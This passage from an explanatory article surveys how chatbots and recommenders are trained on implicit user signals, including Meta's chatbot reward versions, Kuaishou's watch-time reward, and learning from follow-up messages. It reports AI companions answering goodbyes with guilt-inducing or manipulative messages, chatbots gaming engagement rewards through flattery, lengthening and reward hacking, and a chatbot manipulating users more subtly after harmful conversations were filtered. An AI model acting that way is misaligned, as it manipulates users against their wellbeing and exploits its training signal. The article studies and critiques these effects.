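| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | -0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
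| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | -2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

These results give the rule little support. Three versions exceeded 65% on user traffic, and two of them, versions 11 and 14, had the largest gains in breadth, so a strict limit would have blocked both. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected the limit, but version 14's win rate was 68.1%. Elsewhere they mention a limit of 70%, which fits the table better, but only one version exceeded it.

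The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. Meta's new procedure also includes monitoring this gap. But only one of the eight versions failed, so many other rules would fit equally well in hindsight.

The versions also differed in ways unrelated to the reward model. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, about as much as the version's whole gain. A better way to find a limit would be to save several copies of the chatbot from one training run, with win rates from 55% to 75%, and test them on users at the same time. Even then, the limit might change, because Aouad and colleagues' results imply that the safe amount of optimisation depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from.

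### The repairs

Meta kept labellers' comparisons as the main reward. Labellers see both replies at the same point in the same conversation, so the conversation's type and mood are the same for both. They can also recognise that a clarifying question is useful or that a goodbye comes too early. Their choices are still noisy. In an experiment with three labellers per pair, a pointwise model trained on one randomly chosen label for each pair agreed with unanimous verdicts 71.0% of the time. Training only on unanimous pairs gave 70.9%, so removing disputed pairs made almost no difference. Noise mattered more in testing. When tested against single labels, the better of these two models scored only about 1 point above an untrained one, compared with 4 points when tested against unanimous verdicts.

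Meta now uses predicted user reactions only to help select training examples, and it uses just two of the five reactions, continuing and thumbs up. The system generates several replies to a prompt, ranks them and keeps the best one if its score is high enough. The chatbot then learns to imitate the selected replies. This limits the damage from a faulty score, because the best of a few ordinary replies is still fairly ordinary. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can keep moving the chatbot towards whatever scores highest. Even with selection, small shifts can add up over many versions.

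The researchers also remove pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model is less likely to learn to favor replies for either feature. Average length fell from 68 tokens (words or parts of words) in version 8 to 45 in version 15, but the share of replies containing a list rose from 1.2% to 13.2%. Because filtering for length and emojis doesn't stop other features from becoming more common, the team also tracks lists and stock phrases at each stage of training.

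As a further check, each new version has to be evaluated with both the pointwise and the pairwise model. This would not have stopped version 12, because the pairwise model also favored it 66.8% of the time on user traffic. Only the results on internal prompts clearly indicated a problem. The two models started from the same Llama model and were trained on the same comparisons, so they probably share many errors.

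### Engagement and users' benefit

All these repairs help Meta increase engagement more reliably, but people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their experiments, which measure how far a reward model departs from its labels but not how far those labels depart from what people want.

Nie and colleagues describe the service as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being. They report using automatic safety filters, human review of reported characters, adversarial testing before each release and the removal of identifying information from training data. Violations of character creators' instructions also fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. These are real benefits, but the researchers report no measure of users' well-being. Safety filters check for harmful messages, so they can miss a harmful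 habit that involves only messages that seem harmless individually. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led a chatbot to manipulate users more subtly.

A reward for continuing can encourage the opposite fault from a reward for hearts. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user and say goodbye 1,200 times on popular companion apps, which did not include Meta's. The apps answered 37% of these goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that hinted at a secret or tried to make the user feel guilty. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. A model that predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes would count an angry reply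 as a success. The same tactics made people more likely to say they would leave the app, so measuring engagement over a longer period might detect some of the harm.

Surveys also link using chatbots for companionship to lower well-being. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found this link especially among intensive users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed people over time, attributed it partly to less contact with other people. Neither study can rule out that unhappy people are more likely to turn to chatbots.

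Randomised trials avoid this problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to chatbots that were more or less eager to form a relationship. Participants had a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. They found the eager chatbots more engaging by 7.4 points out of 100, but no more helpful, and felt sadder when conversations with them ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health compared with a separate group who chatted only once.

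The eager chatbots' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Meta's live tests lasted seven days, so they may have favoured versions whose appeal would soon fade.

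## Watch time and follow-up messages in place of ratings

Few users click a heart or a thumb, but almost all leave some record of what they did next. A video app records how long people watch each video, and a chatbot's logs contain any messages users wrote after reading an answer. eBay used shoppers' search words as this kind of signal, and Meta tried predicting whether a chat would continue.

### Correcting watch time for a video's length

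The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender system for the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, which has 400 million daily users, including those of its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. OneRec-V2 works much like a language model, but generates a code for the next video instead of the next word.

Raw watch time favours long videos because short ones end after only a few seconds of viewing. Someone who abandons a five-minute video after 40 seconds adds more watch time than someone who watches a 15-second video twice. A system rewarded for every second watched would learn to recommend long videos, whether or not people liked them.

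OneRec-V2 corrects for length in three steps:

1. Sort the videos a user has watched into groups of similar length. The groups get wider as videos get longer, for example 8 to 16 seconds, then 16 to 32.
2. Score each new view by the share of the user's earlier views in the same group that lasted no longer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to the top quarter of views in each training batch, -1 to any video the user marked "dislike", and 0 to the rest.

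Suppose someone watches a 15-second clip to the end, and this is longer than 90% of their earlier views of similar clips. The clip scores 0.9. If the same person watches 40 seconds of a five-minute video, and this is longer than only 30% of their views of similar videos, the video scores 0.3. The clip ranks higher even though the person watched it for less time.

Comparing people with themselves also removes the effect of personal habits, such as letting every video run to the end. But it removes some real preferences too, since long and short videos get similar scores even from someone who enjoys long ones more. A skipped video gets a reward of 0, the same as an average one, so only the dislike button counts against a recommendation.

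### A test scored in minutes

Kuaishou's engineers compared this signal with a reward model that combined several goals. They tested both on live users against the previous system, OneRec-V1. Stay time is the total time people spend in the app.

| Change from OneRec-V1 | Reward model | Direct user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, stay time | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Kuaishou, watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% |
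| Kuaishou, likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Kuaishou, comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Lite, stay time | +0.163% | +0.213% |
| Lite, watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% |
| Lite, likes | +7.8% | +4.0% |
| Lite, comments | +11.3% | +4.0% |

Direct feedback did better than the reward model on stay time in both apps, but it did better on watch time only in the main app. The reward model did better on likes, comments and every other interaction the engineers measured.

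The lead on stay time is also small. In an earlier test of the same direct-feedback method against OneRec-V1, stay time rose by 0.227% in the main app and 0.353% in Lite. The method's two tests therefore differed by 0.07 and 0.14 percentage points, more than the gaps of 0.03 and 0.05 between the two methods in the table. Methods tested at the same time are easier to compare than methods tested separately, but the published results have no margins of error, so the lead could be due to chance.

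Meta reached the opposite conclusion about its chatbots and kept labellers' comparisons as the main reward. The results differ partly because Kuaishou based its reward on watch time and used time in the app as its main outcome, which favoured the signal closest to that outcome. Kuaishou's engineers also attribute the pattern to this, since their reward model had to predict other kinds of engagement as well. If they had chosen comments as the main outcome, the reward model would have done much better than watch time.

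Video recommenders and chatbots also differ as products. Every view of a video produces a watch time that mostly reflects that video, whereas users rarely give a chatbot a heart, and when they do, it may reflect the whole conversation. A recommender also chooses among existing videos, while a chatbot can write whatever gets a reaction, including flattery and repeated goodbyes.

The engineers argue that real feedback avoids reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its reward model. It does avoid those errors, but watch time is only a proxy for enjoyment. A video that promises a surprise and keeps delaying it can hold people's attention without pleasing them.

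Direct feedback also worked better when it concerned the system's own recommendations. When the engineers trained only on views of videos chosen by an older system, comments in the main app fell by 5.0%. When they also included views of videos recommended by OneRec, comments rose by 6.4%.

A larger version of OneRec-V2, trained with direct feedback alone, raised stay time by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in Lite. Seven-day retention rose by only 0.069% and 0.034%. In a separate test where OneRec-V2 handled every request, views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. Watch time is plentiful only for videos that people already see, since a new video has none until the system shows it to someone.

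### What people engage with and what they want to see

Researchers can check whether people's behaviour matches what they say they want by asking them about the same items. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

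A browser extension collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the algorithm's choices scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, so they would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

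Anger may explain some of the mismatch, because someone can reply to an infuriating tweet and still wish they had not seen it. Participants judged that the algorithm's political tweets expressed more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and the tweets also made them feel angrier (by 0.37 standard deviations).

Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by their stated preferences. The resulting top ten contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's selection, mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. Such a small set may have included few civil tweets from political opponents, so a platform with more tweets to choose from could get a different result.

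Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect standard too, as Netflix had found with its star ratings. When people say honestly what they want to see, they may be describing their ideals, their prejudices or what they actually enjoy.

### Estimating long-term satisfaction early

Another approach is to give more weight to behaviour that predicts long-term satisfaction. *GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix does this in a recommender system built on a language model. Long-term outcomes are noisy and arrive late, so Netflix uses historical data to estimate how strongly each kind of short-term engagement is associated with them. It then gives more weight during training to engagements with a high estimated value.

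Suppose 80% of recorded views are new episodes of a familiar series and 20% are films from an unfamiliar genre, and that the films were more strongly associated with long-term satisfaction in past data. If each film view counts double, a model trained with an ordinary log loss will give such films a probability of 0.4/(0.8 + 0.4), or 33%, instead of 20%.

The link may not be causal. Members who try unfamiliar genres may just be keener on Netflix, in which case recommending unfamiliar films to everyone would not make others more satisfied. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a study of a platform with billions of users, compares people who started with the same visiting frequency to find behaviour that predicts more frequent visits over five months. This reduces the problem, but these people can still differ in other ways, such as how much free time they are about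 to have.

Spotify's researchers tried to avoid relying on a fixed proxy. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice between waiting weeks for the full outcome and learning quickly from an imperfect substitute. Their method starts with an estimate of the long-term outcome and updates it as partial results arrive, so it can act on the first few days of listening while accounting for uncertainty about the rest.

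A later paper, also called *Impatient Bandits* (2025), reports a live test of this approach. For each recommendation shown, people's active days over the next 60 days rose by 7% and their listening time rose by more than 10%. However, people discovered slightly fewer shows per recommendation, so a developer who judged the new system by discoveries alone would have rejected it.

Pinterest's method, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), includes negative rewards for behaviour that predicts poor long-term outcomes and positive rewards for recommendations that lead people to new interests. These methods use longer-term signals than a single click, but return visits and listening time are still behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that flattery could increase return visits too.

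### Turning a complaint into a training pair

A follow-up message can contain more information than watch time because the user may explain what was wrong. A user who writes "make it shorter" specifies what to change, whereas a thumbs down provides at most one bit.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o classify users' messages:

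| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Their main method turns the attempts with feedback into training data:

1. Find a follow-up that asks for a correction or improvement.
2. Have the model rewrite its original answer to take account of the follow-up, without mentioning it.
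3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and apply further quality filters.
4. Train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, given only the conversation before the follow-up and a summary of that user's preferences.

The last step leaves out the follow-up because the goal is for the model to give the better answer on its first attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary training on whole exchanges improved a model's second attempts but barely changed its first ones. Their feedback came from another model rather than users.

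For training on the pairs, Jin and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the model's own probabilities:

P(rewrite preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(g_rewrite - g_original)))

Here g is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before training, and β controls how strongly each pair affects the model. Training raises P by making the rewrite more likely relative to the original.

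The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In a control, they used the same procedure, but the model wrote new answers without access to the follow-up or the original answer. The first column below shows how often OpenAI's o3 chose each model's answers over ChatGPT's original ones. The other columns show scores on standard tests of following instructions, and the AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

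| Training | Wins against ChatGPT | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers, without follow-ups | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites, with follow-ups | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement did not require users' feedback. Follow-ups added 5.7 of the 19.5 percentage points gained against ChatGPT and very little on the standard tests. On AlpacaEval, they added 0.5 points with the correction for length and 7.5 without it, so the model had probably learned to write longer answers, which may also have helped it against ChatGPT. Ten human judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare the trained model with the control.

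The method also still depended on a reward model to select which material from the follow-ups was worth training on. With the quality filters, training on follow-ups improved results by 23.4 points on users' conversations and 17.7 on the standard tests, but without them the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points.

For requests without a follow-up, the researchers generated 64 answers and had the reward model choose the best and worst based on the summary of the user's preferences. They also reported gains in mathematics and science, but those experiments used simulated users to point out mistakes.

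### When a follow-up is not a correction

Some messages that look like feedback are just follow-up questions. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how its social classes view the practice. The classifier counted the second question as feedback, although the user may have liked the first answer and become curious. Training on such a pair teaches the model to answer follow-up questions before users ask them.

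Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using follow-up messages in training can make a model worse. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to prompts from real conversations, then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate them. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench consists of short questions written by researchers, and WildBench consists of longer, more detailed requests from real users.

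| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | -19.0 |
| Random prompts, no feedback used | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that led to complaints, no feedback used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Prompts that led to complaints, feedback used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped on short questions but hurt on detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Their method also lacked the quality filters that helped Jin and colleagues so much.

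Praise can be misleading too. On a site where people test chatbots, prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than random ones, and many came from users encouraging the model to break its safety rules. Feedback was also hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it missed 64% of the real feedback, and 39% of the messages it labelled as feedback were something else.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluations are partly to blame. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the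 large model and 54% for the small one.

A revision can fix the user's complaint and still be worse overall, so the judge was not necessarily wrong. The automatic check for fixed problems also agreed poorly with people on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is stronger for answers with an error planted by the researchers, because the check agreed well with people on those (0.81). The judge still chose the large model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. Benchmarks scored by models are therefore a doubtful test of user feedback, but the experiment compared revised answers and did not show that training on them helps.

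Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered the feedback, and found that only 47.9% of it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction helps that person, but a model that learned it as a general rule would give everyone vegan recipes.

### Purchases, complaints and silence

Shopping assistants can also learn from purchases, since some conversations end in one. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. They first rewarded a model for ranking the purchased product near the top of its recommendations. They then gave a copy of the model the shopper's next message and trained the original to match the copy's word probabilities without seeing that message.

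| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Shopper's concern resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Follow-ups | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then follow-ups | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Each signal mainly improved the outcome closest to it, as at Kuaishou. The researchers used old logs and had another model judge whether the tested models had resolved shoppers' concerns, so the results do not show that shoppers would buy more or be happier. The purchase data also include only successful sessions, which leaves out people who found nothing they wanted.

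Zhang and colleagues discard messages in which a shopper changes the subject, but they treat the assistant's final answer as rejected if the shopper neither replies nor buys anything. This seems reasonable in one case, where a shopper asked for clothes that could arrive the same day, the assistant recommended products that would arrive the next day, and the shopper left. But another shopper might leave to think about a good suggestion or to buy the product in a physical shop.

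With a general chatbot, silence often means that the user was satisfied. Jin and colleagues attribute the rarity of praise to users leaving once they have what they want. How often silence follows a good answer depends on how good the answers are overall. Suppose users leave silently after 95% of good answers and 70% of bad ones. If 90% of answers are good, 92% of the silent users got a good answer. If only 30% are good, 37% did. The developer therefore can't interpret silence without already knowing the quality of the answers, which is what the signal is supposed to measure.

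Follow-ups also come disproportionately from people who keep trying. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot. From this data, Jin and colleagues kept only English prompts and users with 3 to 100 conversations, then had a language model select the users who gave meaningful feedback. This excluded anyone who gave up on the chatbot after one bad answer. Training on data from 1,268 users still worked better than training on the same amount from just 10.
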